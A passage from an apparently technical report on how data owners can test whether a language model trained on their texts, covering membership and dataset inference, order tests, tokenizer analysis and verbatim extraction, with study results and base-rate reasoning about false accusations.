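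Suppose the loss on *x* averages 2.40 in the models that trained with it and 2.50 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 2.42, Λ is about 3.3, meaning that this loss is 3.3 times as likely if the model trained on *x*. A version of the test that needs less compute uses only models trained without *x* and calculates how unusual the suspect model's loss would be among them. A loss of 2.42 is 1.6 standard deviations below their average, and about 5.5% of models trained without *x* would have a loss that low or lower by chance.

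LiRA measures the difficulty of each text directly, but it is expensive. Training Olmo 3 cost an estimated $2.75 million, so training 128 reference models like it would cost about $350 million. Doing the same for a leading model would cost far more.

### Why language models are harder to test than classifiers

In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues showed that membership inference worked on classifiers. They trained imitation models on data they knew, then used those models to learn how a classifier's outputs differ between examples it was trained on and examples it wasn't. Developers often train classifiers with many passes over a small dataset, which makes the classifiers overconfident on the training examples.

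Language models turned out to be much harder. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They used the Pile's training set for members and its test set for non-members. These are the results for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, on text from the whole Pile:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.515 |
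| Min-K% | 0.521 |
| Reference model | 0.558 |

No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except program code, where the best score was 0.717, for a smaller Pythia model.

Duan and colleagues attribute the tests' low accuracy partly to the size of the datasets, which leads models to learn general patterns more than particular texts. Developers also usually train on each text only about once. When the team tested models trained repeatedly on the same data, accuracy rose steadily with each additional pass.

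The third explanation is that non-member texts overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the non-member Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 39.3% of those in the scientific papers. A model can therefore have trained on much of the text in a document that wasn't in its training data. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because code overlapped the most, at 76.9%, and was still the easiest to classify.

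### Tests that a blind classifier can beat

Other researchers had reported far better results, often because their benchmarks were flawed. To measure a test's accuracy, they needed texts that a model had certainly not trained on, and the easy way was to use texts written after the model came out. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

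The two groups differ in much more than membership. An article that mentions the 2023 Chinese balloon over North America can't date from 2016, and a tester can know this without querying the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Debeshee Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on just the words in each WikiMIA article. Without access to any language model, the classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, much better than the best published membership test on the same articles.

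A high score on such a benchmark may only show that a test can tell old text from new. Even Duan and colleagues' careful benchmark had a milder version of this problem. They removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training data, which changed the kind of text that remained. On some parts of the benchmark, a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

Wang and colleagues avoided the flaw by using versions of Pythia saved partway through training. Its developers had shuffled the data, so the texts used just before and just after each save were alike on average, but the saved version had trained only on the earlier ones. Classifiers that never queried the model scored between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance, as expected. None of the six membership tests scored significantly above chance on any of the models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

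### LiRA on language models

These results left open whether the tests that need little compute were too weak or language models retain too little trace of their training texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to settle this by running LiRA at a much larger scale than before. They trained over 4,000 models on random subsets of C4, a public collection of web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. Using 256 barely improved the results. They trained each model for a single pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio.

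| Parameters of the model tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So LiRA detects a trace more often than chance. But no AUC in the table reached 0.7, even though Hayes and colleagues knew the exact training procedure and drew their data from the same pool. They had expected roughly the same AUC at every model size and could only suggest why it varied, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from the table to models a thousand times larger. Repetition helped here too, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model with 44 million parameters trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

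### A real training run with and without the text

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closer to producing two versions of a model that people use, one trained on a given text and one not. The Allen Institute for AI had published OLMo 2 1B along with its data, its training order and a version saved before the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining. The team repeated that last stage but replaced about 0.1% of the text with its own documents. It had paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chosen one from each pair to insert. The institute's own model was a near-perfect reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, without the inserted documents.

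The main results come from 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The model trained on each inserted document only once.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.517 |
| Loss | 0.519 |
| Min-K% | 0.527 |
| Reference: the version saved before this stage | 0.603 |
| Reference: the same stage with the data in another order | 0.745 |
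| Reference: the near-perfect one | 0.767 |

Training on a document once lowered its loss by an average of 0.022 compared with its partner's. The effect was in the right direction in 85% of pairs, so it clearly exists. But even with the near-perfect reference, the test caught only 3.8% of the members at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

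The test fails on most documents because the loss also changes on documents outside the training data. The team had inserted many arXiv papers into the training data, and its model became better at predicting arXiv papers in general. The loss fell by 0.042 on papers the model hadn't trained on, and training on a particular paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. An owner could easily mistake the general effect for evidence of theft. If a developer lawfully trains on thousands of engineering reports, its model will also have an unusually low loss on a stolen report the developer never had.

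Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document helps, if the tester has enough similar documents that the model certainly didn't train on. With separate thresholds, the test caught 52% of the StackExchange posts, which are short and formulaic, but still only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers.

Owners have a better chance of detecting a text that was repeated in training. The share of arXiv papers detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each. After the institute's full post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained. Pooling many documents also makes detection much easier, as the next section explains.

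The copy that the owner tests may also differ from the one in the training data, since developers clean and reformat text. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers in LaTeX, the format many scientists write in, and tested the text of the PDF versions, the effect was about a third as large. Duan and colleagues found that changing a tiny fraction of a text's tokens could make the tests classify it as a non-member, often more confidently than they classified real non-members. Conversely, *What Really is a Member?*, a 2025 paper on discrediting membership tests, warns that a disgruntled author could plant specially written text in a training set so that a test would falsely flag a work the developer never used.

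### Tests that need only the model's answers

The tests described so far all need token probabilities, which the leading commercial services mostly don't provide for text a user supplies. Some newer methods use only the model's written answers.

Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, give the model the beginning of a text and ask it several times for the next word. They score how close in meaning the answers are to the real next word, then move forward one word and do the same again. They repeat the process with several texts known not to be in the training data placed in front of the text, and compare the two scores. On Wikipedia text, versions of the method reached AUCs between 0.75 and 0.90 on GPT-5-Chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, commercial models from 2025.

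These high scores do not reliably measure membership, because the benchmark has the same flaw as WikiMIA. Its members describe events from 2015 and 2016, while its non-members describe events from 2025. ReCaLL, an older test that also places known non-members in front of the text, scored 0.961 on a Pythia model in Yi and Li's benchmark. On the cleaner comparison by Wang and colleagues, it scored between 0.487 and 0.498 on smaller Pythia models. One likely reason for the difference is that text about 2025 makes other text about 2025 easier to predict, whether or not the model trained on either.

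Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much the dates of the texts affect membership inference in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. They gave a model the first half of a text, collected 50 continuations and checked how many of the original words came back in matching sequences. For GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.83 when the members were old articles and the non-members were new ones, but 0.55 when they were old and new versions of the same articles. The second comparison may be too strict, because a new version can keep a lot of the old wording, but the drop suggests that most of the first result came from differences in subject and date.

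In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each text, and classified the text as a member if the suspect model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC across six models was 0.873. But the team had just fine-tuned the models on the member texts, and the method worked less well on larger datasets. The method is therefore more relevant to a small stolen set of expert answers than to a book among trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

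### How often an accusation would be right

Suppose a tester checks 1,000 texts and 10% of them really were in the training data. The test has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, which is a bit better than the plain comparison with a near-perfect reference managed in the OLMo experiment. It flags 5 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members. Only 5 of the 14 accusations are correct, or about 36%. In general,

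share of accusations that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the prior, the share of texts that were members before testing, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A positive result here multiplies the odds of membership by 5, the ratio of the two rates. If the tester already has other evidence that makes membership as likely as not, a positive result raises the probability to 83%. If the prior is one in 1,000, it raises it to only about 0.5%.

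A test's AUC does not show how many training texts it would catch at a low false positive rate, or what share of its accusations would be right. In the OLMo experiment, a test with an AUC of 0.767 had a true positive rate of 3.8%. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 79% of its accusations would be right at a prior of 50%, but only 17% at a prior of 5%. They propose that claims about single documents should include the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and the share of accusations that are right at a stated prior. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) also objects to relying on accuracy and AUC, and calls for a standard benchmark. However, its review is not a reliable guide to the individual experiments, since it lists the random split used by Hayes and colleagues as one assembled after training.

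Jebreel and colleagues found similar problems with LiRA on image and shopping-record classifiers, where it is best regarded. They gave the tester 256 reference models, but they trained the suspect model with the usual methods for preventing overconfidence, set thresholds without using its training data, and assumed a prior probability of membership of 10% or less. Under these conditions, the share of accusations that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to much less. The records that LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates also changed a lot when the training was repeated. An owner should therefore be cautious about relying on a single record that barely passes a strict threshold.

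### The argument that these tests cannot prove training

The base-rate calculation assumes that the tester knows the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that for a commercial model nobody outside the developer can know it. Their argument goes as follows:

1. To convince a judge, an owner must show that the test would be unlikely to accuse a developer who hadn't trained on *x*. In other words, its false positive rate must be low.
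2. That rate depends on how models trained without *x* behave on *x*.
3. The owner can't observe such models, because the training data and methods are secret and retraining would cost too much.
4. The available substitutes don't give the same rate.
5. The owner therefore can't show that the false positive rate is low, however striking the result.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model didn't train on and count how many it flags. Besides the problem of dates, this measures how one model behaves on many texts, but the owner needs to know how often the test would flag their text across models that weren't trained on it. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that half of all models trained without *x* have a loss of 0 on it and half have a loss of 1, while every other non-member always has a loss of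 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other texts, so it would seem to have no false positives, even though its false positive rate on *x* is 50%.

Another substitute is to compare texts published just before the model's cutoff date with texts published just after it, since the two groups are nearly alike. But this can't help the owner of an older text. The developer may also have copied the website that published the texts a year before the official cutoff, in which case none of the tested texts are members. Or the developer may have added newer data after the cutoff.

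A third possibility is to compare the published text with the author's private drafts, but a final version usually differs in quality from its drafts. Zhang and colleagues think a deeper problem is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web, so the unpublished alternative is no longer a fair comparison. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" just as likely as "Harry Potter", a model that had never trained on the novels would still have a lower loss on the version with Harry Potter, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him.

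They accept that membership inference works well for researchers who control the training. For data owners, they recommend other kinds of evidence, such as random strings planted before publication or long passages that the model reproduces word for word. Later sections discuss both.

### Replies to the argument

The third step holds better for some models than for others. In the OLMo experiment, a reference trained on the same data in a different order gave 92% of the near-perfect reference's advantage over chance. An outsider could therefore approximate the other world for a model with a fully published recipe, but this reference used the model's exact training data, which few developers disclose. A court could order a secretive developer to retrain a model without *x*, but a court with that power could also order the developer to hand over the training data, which would make a statistical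 test unnecessary.

Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than pretraining, and many developers publish a model's weights from before this stage. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses this earlier version as a ready-made reference. This could help the owner of stolen expert labels, which developers mostly use in fine-tuning. However, the earlier version lacks all of the fine-tuning data, not just the disputed text. If a developer fine-tuned on its own medical answers, the model's loss on someone else's medical answers would fall too. The OLMo test had this weakness because its reference was the version saved before the last training stage, and its AUC was only 0.603.

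*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a procedure to existing tests that limits the expected share of false accusations among the texts they flag. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim. Banaei and colleagues tried a standard procedure of this kind with a limit of 5%, and warn that it relies on having suitable non-members for comparison. When half of the candidate documents were members, the plain comparison with the near-perfect reference identified none of the 4,832. The version adjusted for noise identified only 54 on average, along with three non-members.

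*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), by a team that includes two of the researchers behind the original argument, proposes a substitute for reference models. The method tests the suspect model on examples that closely resemble *x*, called neighbours, and uses those scores in place of LiRA's models trained without *x*. The neighbours must be similar enough to *x* to be equally difficult, but not so similar that training on *x* changes their scores too. The method recovered much of LiRA's accuracy on image classifiers. It assumes that a model not trained on *x* would behave much the same on *x* as on its neighbours. That assumption fails in the extreme example, which is artificial. A judge might reasonably accept it for ordinary prose, but nobody has shown that it holds for large language models.

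The Harry Potter objection is often weaker for stolen data than for published books. An internal report that hackers copied from a company's server has no fan pages or reviews, so it has probably had almost no influence on the rest of the web. If the company had chosen at random which of several equivalent versions to store on that server, it could fairly compare the stolen version with the others, but few companies do this without intending to. Without such versions, the company has to compare the stolen file with files from other years or departments, and the differences between them could lead to a false accusation.

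## Dataset inference on a whole collection

Hackers who break into a company's file server usually take thousands of documents. Dataset inference averages the membership scores of all these documents, so a difference too small to reveal anything about one document can become clear across the collection.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose a membership score has an AUC of 0.52, about what Duan and colleagues found for Min-K% on the largest Pythia model. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width, their averages differ by 0.071 standard deviations. The two sets of scores overlap almost completely, so the score is useless for judging a single text.

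Now suppose the owner has *n* suspect texts and *n* held-out texts, meaning similar texts that the model certainly didn't train on. The random error in the difference between the two averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Dividing the difference by this error gives the z-score:

z = 0.071 × √(*n*/2)

| Texts on each side | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
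| 3,600 | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.0000003 |

With 3,600 texts on each side, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 750 tests. If the developer trained on only half of the suspect texts, the average difference would halve, and the owner would need 14,400 texts on each side for the same z-score.

The calculation assumes that the texts are independent. If the owner cuts 36 long reports into 3,600 passages on each side, and a tenth of the variation in scores comes from differences between reports, the correct z-score is only about 0.9.

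A more serious problem is that a difference in style between the two sets can have the same effect on the test as training. Suppose the model never trained on any of the company's files, but the held-out reports come from a later year and contain slightly more unfamiliar product names. If that shifts their average score by 0.071 standard deviations, 3,600 texts on each side again give a z-score of 3.0. Using more texts makes the mistake worse, because 10,000 on each side give a z-score of 5.0. A small p-value is evidence that the two sets differ, whether the cause is training or style.

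Such a difference could easily go unnoticed. In the previous section's OLMo experiment, training on a document once lowered its loss by only 0.022 on average, and a new report template might change the loss by as much.

### Combining many weak scores

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned pooling into a full procedure for language models:

1. The owner supplies the suspect texts and a held-out set. The tester divides each into texts for learning and texts for testing.
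2. The tester computes 52 membership scores for each learning text. They include the loss, Min-K%, comparisons with reference models, and the change in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms.
3. A linear regression finds the weighting of these scores that best separates the suspect texts from the held-out ones.
4. The tester applies the weighting to the texts kept for testing and uses a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, to get a p-value.
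5. The tester repeats this with ten random divisions of the texts and combines the p-values.

The weighting matters because no single score worked on every kind of text. The score based on swapping in synonyms worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. Testing on separate texts matters too, because a regression with 52 adjustable weights can always find a combination that separates two sets by luck.

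The combined p-value is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₀), which is never smaller than the largest of the ten. The threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used is therefore stricter than it looks, because even ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096.

"LLM Dataset Inference: Did You Train on My Dataset?" tested its method on 20 parts of the Pile, comparing 1,000 training texts from each part with 1,000 from its validation set, which the Pythia models had not trained on. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. The method worked better on larger models and on models whose training data contained duplicates.

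The check for false positives compared two halves of each validation set, and the p-value stayed above 0.1 every time. But 20 comparisons without an error are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 14%. Since both halves came from the same validation set, the check also couldn't reveal a difference in style between the training and validation texts.

The validation texts may have differed slightly from the training texts. Maini and colleagues mention that the validation set contains no duplicates of training texts, and removing duplicates could have made it slightly less typical. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰ from 1,000 texts on each side also implies an AUC of roughly 0.64 for single texts, well above what Duan and colleagues found for most scores on the same models. The learned weighting could account for this, but so could a small difference in style. Running the test on a model that never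 trained on the Pile would help to tell these explanations apart.

Pooling also works on fine-tuned models. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on collections of documents about invented events, then compared pooled, loss-based tests with watermark tests. The loss-based tests identified the collections used in training almost perfectly, except when a small collection appeared only once.

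### Whether the victim of a breach has a held-out set

The method requires access to the model's loss and a held-out set of texts that have stayed private, so that the developer can't have trained on them. The held-out and suspect texts must come from the same distribution, as if someone had divided one pile of documents at random. Comparing the loss on the two sets then cancels the general effect that misleads single-text tests. For example, a developer who lawfully trains on other engineering reports lowers the loss on the stolen and held-out reports equally.

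The victim of a breach will usually not have comparable data that wasn't stolen. Hackers tend to copy whatever they can reach, so the company is mostly left with files from other departments or later years. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) adds that the source of the original data may no longer exist, making it impossible to collect more. Maini and colleagues suggest using an author's rejected drafts instead, but Zhang and colleagues consider this substitute unreliable.

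An interrupted theft could leave a suitable set by accident. If the hackers copied files in the order of randomly generated names and the company cut them off halfway, the remaining files would be close to a random sample. The company would need logs showing exactly which files left its network.

Setting held-out texts aside in advance is more reliable. A supplier with 72,000 expert answers could pick 5% at random and keep them offline, which would give it the 3,600 held-out texts in the example. But its customers would not get those answers, and the supplier might be able to use the set only once, because a developer who obtained it during a dispute could later train on it.

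The test in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) works without token probabilities but still needs a held-out set. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on the disputed data, measures how much its answers change, and compares this with the change for texts the model has never trained on.

### False accusations

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tried the original method with what looked like an ideal held-out set. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them for one pass. Then they compared two groups of the remaining posts. The model had trained on neither group, but the test wrongly indicated that it had trained on one. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post and below 0.001 with more.

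A classifier that used only the text could barely tell the two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.52. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small difference to each post having its own subject. Passages from the same post resemble each other, so the groups differ depending on which posts ended up in each by chance. A test that treats every passage as independent can easily mistake this for a real effect, as in the example of the 36 reports. They also warn that a dishonest owner could supply a held-out set that differs slightly from the suspect texts.

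Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that the method can give false positives on public benchmarks. Many benchmarks have separate training and test questions, so the test questions look like a natural held-out set. The method correctly found that three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But it also flagged the training questions of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, for all three models, none of which had trained on them. The positive results alone would not have been enough to distinguish these six false positives from the three correct ones.

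The method also failed to detect that seven medical models had trained on questions from an American medical licensing exam, which are fairly close to the expert labels that a thief might want. Zarzecki and colleagues counted 201 correct results in 335 trials of three methods, including some trials with only small collections.

### Making a held-out set afterwards

If no suitable texts exist, the owner could try to generate them, but simple paraphrasing works badly. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts, a classifier could distinguish the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

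They did better by cutting the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuning a language model on some of them. They gave this model the beginnings of the other snippets and had it write new endings. The real endings became the suspect set and the generated ones the held-out set. A classifier could then tell the two apart with an AUC of only 0.52.

Even that much difference can cause a false accusation, so they added a correction. They trained one classifier to separate real from generated endings using only the text, and another using the text plus the suspect model's membership scores. If the suspect model never trained on the documents, its scores should not help the second classifier. They therefore tested whether the second classifier was significantly better than the first.

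On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it hadn't. On 16 parts of the Pile, every p-value was below 0.05 for training texts and above 0.05 for other texts. But four of the 16 p-values for other texts were only between 0.06 and 0.09, so the original method's threshold of 0.1 would have led to four false accusations.

Zarzecki and colleagues got much worse results with only 2,000 documents per collection. The method missed all 16 cases in which a model had trained on a collection, and it falsely flagged one collection of texts not used in training for all four models. With a generator trained on nearly all of each collection, it produced no false positives but still missed nine of the 16 cases. A company that lost hundreds of thousands of documents might have enough text for this method, but the owner of a small set of expert answers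 probably would not.

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate what share of an image collection a developer used by comparing the images with versions altered by an image generator. They also pass the originals through part of the same generator, so that both sets carry its artefacts. For one model, the estimated share was wrong by about six percentage points on average. They tested only image generators, so it's unclear how well the method would work for text.

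Another method, CoDeC, does not need held-out texts. It places one record from the collection in front of another and checks whether this helps the model predict the second. If it doesn't help, the model may have been trained on the collection. But when Zarzecki and colleagues tried CoDeC on four parts of the Pile, it flagged both the training and the validation texts for every model.

### The order test

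*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no texts other than the file itself. It applies to files whose records have no natural order, and compares the probability a model assigns to the records in their actual order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled versions. A model that trained on the file may have learned the order of its records, and so assign that order a higher probability. Without that training, the actual order would have a higher probability only by chance.

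In the simplest version, the tester joins the records in their stored order, computes the probability that the model gives the whole sequence, and does the same for *m* random orders:

p = (number of shuffled versions more probable than the original + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the original order is more probable under the model than each of 99 shuffled orders, the p-value is 0.01. Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take far more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also cut the file into about 50 blocks. They compare each block's original order with the average of its shuffled versions, then use a t-test to check whether the original orders are more probable overall.

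Both sides of the comparison contain the same records, so differences in style, subject or date can't produce a false accusation. The test also largely avoids the objection by Zhang and colleagues that nobody can know how a model would have behaved without the data. If the owner put the records in random order, every order is equally likely to be the real one, whatever else the developer trained on.

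Oren and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten shuffled benchmark files. The test did not detect the three files that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For a file of 1,000 records that appeared ten times, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In a second experiment, the test detected some files that appeared twice and became fairly reliable at about four copies.

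The guarantee fails if the records have a natural order. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for models that couldn't have trained on them, so Oren and colleagues left those files out. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several models with about 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all but one. It flagged XQuAD, among other benchmarks, which groups its questions by the passage they refer to. Unless the testers broke up those groups, a model could assign the original order a higher probability without having trained on the benchmark.

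Most stolen databases have the same problem:

| Stolen collection | Is the order arbitrary? |
|---|---|
| Emails, chat messages, call records | No, they run by date |
| Customer records with account numbers | No, if the numbers rise from one record to the next |
| Personnel files sorted by surname | No, the alphabetical order is visible |
| Source code | No, neighbouring files are often related |
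| Patient records in random order | Yes, if no sorted identifier appears in the text |
| Expert answers that the supplier shuffled | Yes |

An owner can sometimes still test a file sorted by date by shuffling only the records that share a date, provided that their order within each day is arbitrary.

Even a suitable file leaves a detectable trace only if the developer trains on neighbouring records together, as might happen if a whole database export went into pretraining as one long document. Developers usually treat expert answers as separate examples and shuffle them before fine-tuning, which destroys the original order. So the order test is valid for shuffled expert answers but would probably miss most thefts of them. A positive result would still be much stronger evidence than one from a comparison with doubtful held-out texts.

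### What a tokenizer can reveal

Before training a model, developers build a tokenizer, the fixed vocabulary that divides text into tokens. The usual method starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting list of merges reflects what was common in the sample. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate their bills, even when the models are closed.

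Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of a tokenizer's merges to estimate the mixture of text it was trained on. Suppose one pair occurs 10 times per thousand in English and 2 in code, while another occurs 12 times per thousand in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged the second pair first, that pair must have been at least as common in the training text as the first. So if code made up a share *c* of the text, 12*c* must be at least 10(1 − *c*) + 2*c*, which means code made up at least half. Combining thousands of such inequalities gives a close estimate of the mixture.

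By this method, code made up about 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's was not in English. Books appeared to make up between 7% and 26% of the training text for every tokenizer studied. The book figures don't show that any developer used pirated copies, since the method estimates how much of the text resembles books and can't identify particular titles.

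In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) test for particular collections by looking for rare tokens. OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, contain the token "davidjl", apparently part of a Reddit user's name. A string enters the vocabulary only if it is frequent in the sample used to train the tokenizer, which suggests that the sample included data from Reddit.

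Their best test trains 96 tokenizers on random samples of web text, some with the disputed collection and some without, and checks which group shares more of its distinctive tokens with the suspect tokenizer. Training 96 large language models would take too much compute, but training 96 of these tokenizers took little more than two hours. When the collection was the pages of a single website, the AUC was 0.771, and the test detected 35% of the websites used in training at a 1% false positive rate. For websites with 800 to 1,200 pages, the AUC rose to 0.882 and the detection rate to 62.5%.

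These results probably overstate how well the test would work on a commercial tokenizer. Tong and colleagues trained their tokenizers on about 840,000 web pages, so a website with 1,000 pages supplied more than a thousandth of the total. A stolen collection would normally be a much smaller share of the text a leading company uses to train its tokenizer. Developers can also weaken the test by removing rare tokens. Removing those that occurred fewer than 64 times lowered the overall AUC to 0.717 and made the tokenizer only slightly less efficient.

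A tokenizer's training data may also differ from the model's. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so a distinctive token among them would be evidence about OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. And if a developer obtained stolen files after building its tokenizer, or used them only for fine-tuning, the files would not affect the vocabulary.

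## Data fingerprints in what a model reproduces

Membership and dataset inference rely on a slight fall in loss and need suitable comparison texts. An owner can also look for a more obvious sign, a data fingerprint that appears in the model's output. A fingerprint is a trait that the data had before anyone thought of theft, such as the exact wording of a passage, an uncorrected error or an odd name. Canaries and watermarks, by contrast, are marks that an owner plants. Because nobody chose the fingerprint at random, the owner has to estimate its false positive rate rather than calculate it.

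Models also leave fingerprints in the text they write, which identify the model rather than the data it trained on. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a classifier to recognise which model wrote a text, and *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that these fingerprints are similar within a family of models and that fine-tuning can change them.

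### Testing for verbatim recall

The strongest fingerprint is usually the text itself. In the standard test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the disputed text and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Researchers call an exact match "extraction". In the simplest version, the model picks the most probable token at every step, so the result is either yes or no.

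Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring the probability of the exact continuation instead. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A tester who can see token probabilities can compute this product in one run, without generating any text. It is tiny unless the model gives nearly every token a high probability. Even if each token has a probability of 0.9, *p* is only about 0.5%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%. That threshold corresponds to an average loss of about 0.14 per token, compared with about 1.9 for ordinary text in the earlier scaling-law example.

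Exact matching misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B gave the exact wording a probability of 14.3%, but its most probable continuation differed slightly from the original, so a yes-or-no test for an exact match missed the passage. Adding the probabilities of two nearly identical continuations raised the total to 35.8%. For OLMo 2 32B, counting near-verbatim matches raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

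### Why a long match is strong evidence

Zhang and colleagues, who reject ordinary membership tests as proof, accept this kind of evidence. They give a rough limit:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If a writer had just two equally plausible choices at each of 50 tokens, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible continuations, and a tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have a false positive rate of about one in a trillion. Real continuations are not equally plausible. After "1 2 3 4", for example, only one is likely. The argument therefore works for text that is long and hard to predict.

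Reproducing a text is also not evidence of training on it if the prompt gives the text away. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat passages contained in the prompt, and it copied unseen texts as often as training texts. They also tried a published method that searches for a prompt that will produce a chosen sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it worked as well for a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained, as for a famous quotation from hockey player Wayne Gretzky.

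To see how much length matters, they tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff:

| | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False positive rate estimated from later passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |

By these figures, a 10-token match multiplies the odds that the model trained on the passage by about 4, and a 50-token match by about 19. The factor of 19 is probably much too low, because the 0.04% comes from a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data. The two groups also differ in date, a problem that spoiled other benchmarks, but a newer subject is unlikely to explain why a model fails to reproduce 50 tokens word for word.

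Books give an even clearer separation. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is one trillionth of their threshold.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) seem to contradict this. They repeated an earlier experiment in which a model completes texts that never appeared verbatim in its training data, and their model completed 74.4% of them exactly. Cooper and colleagues reply that such work overlooks near-duplicates, and that a model trained on a slightly altered copy of a text has in effect trained on the text.

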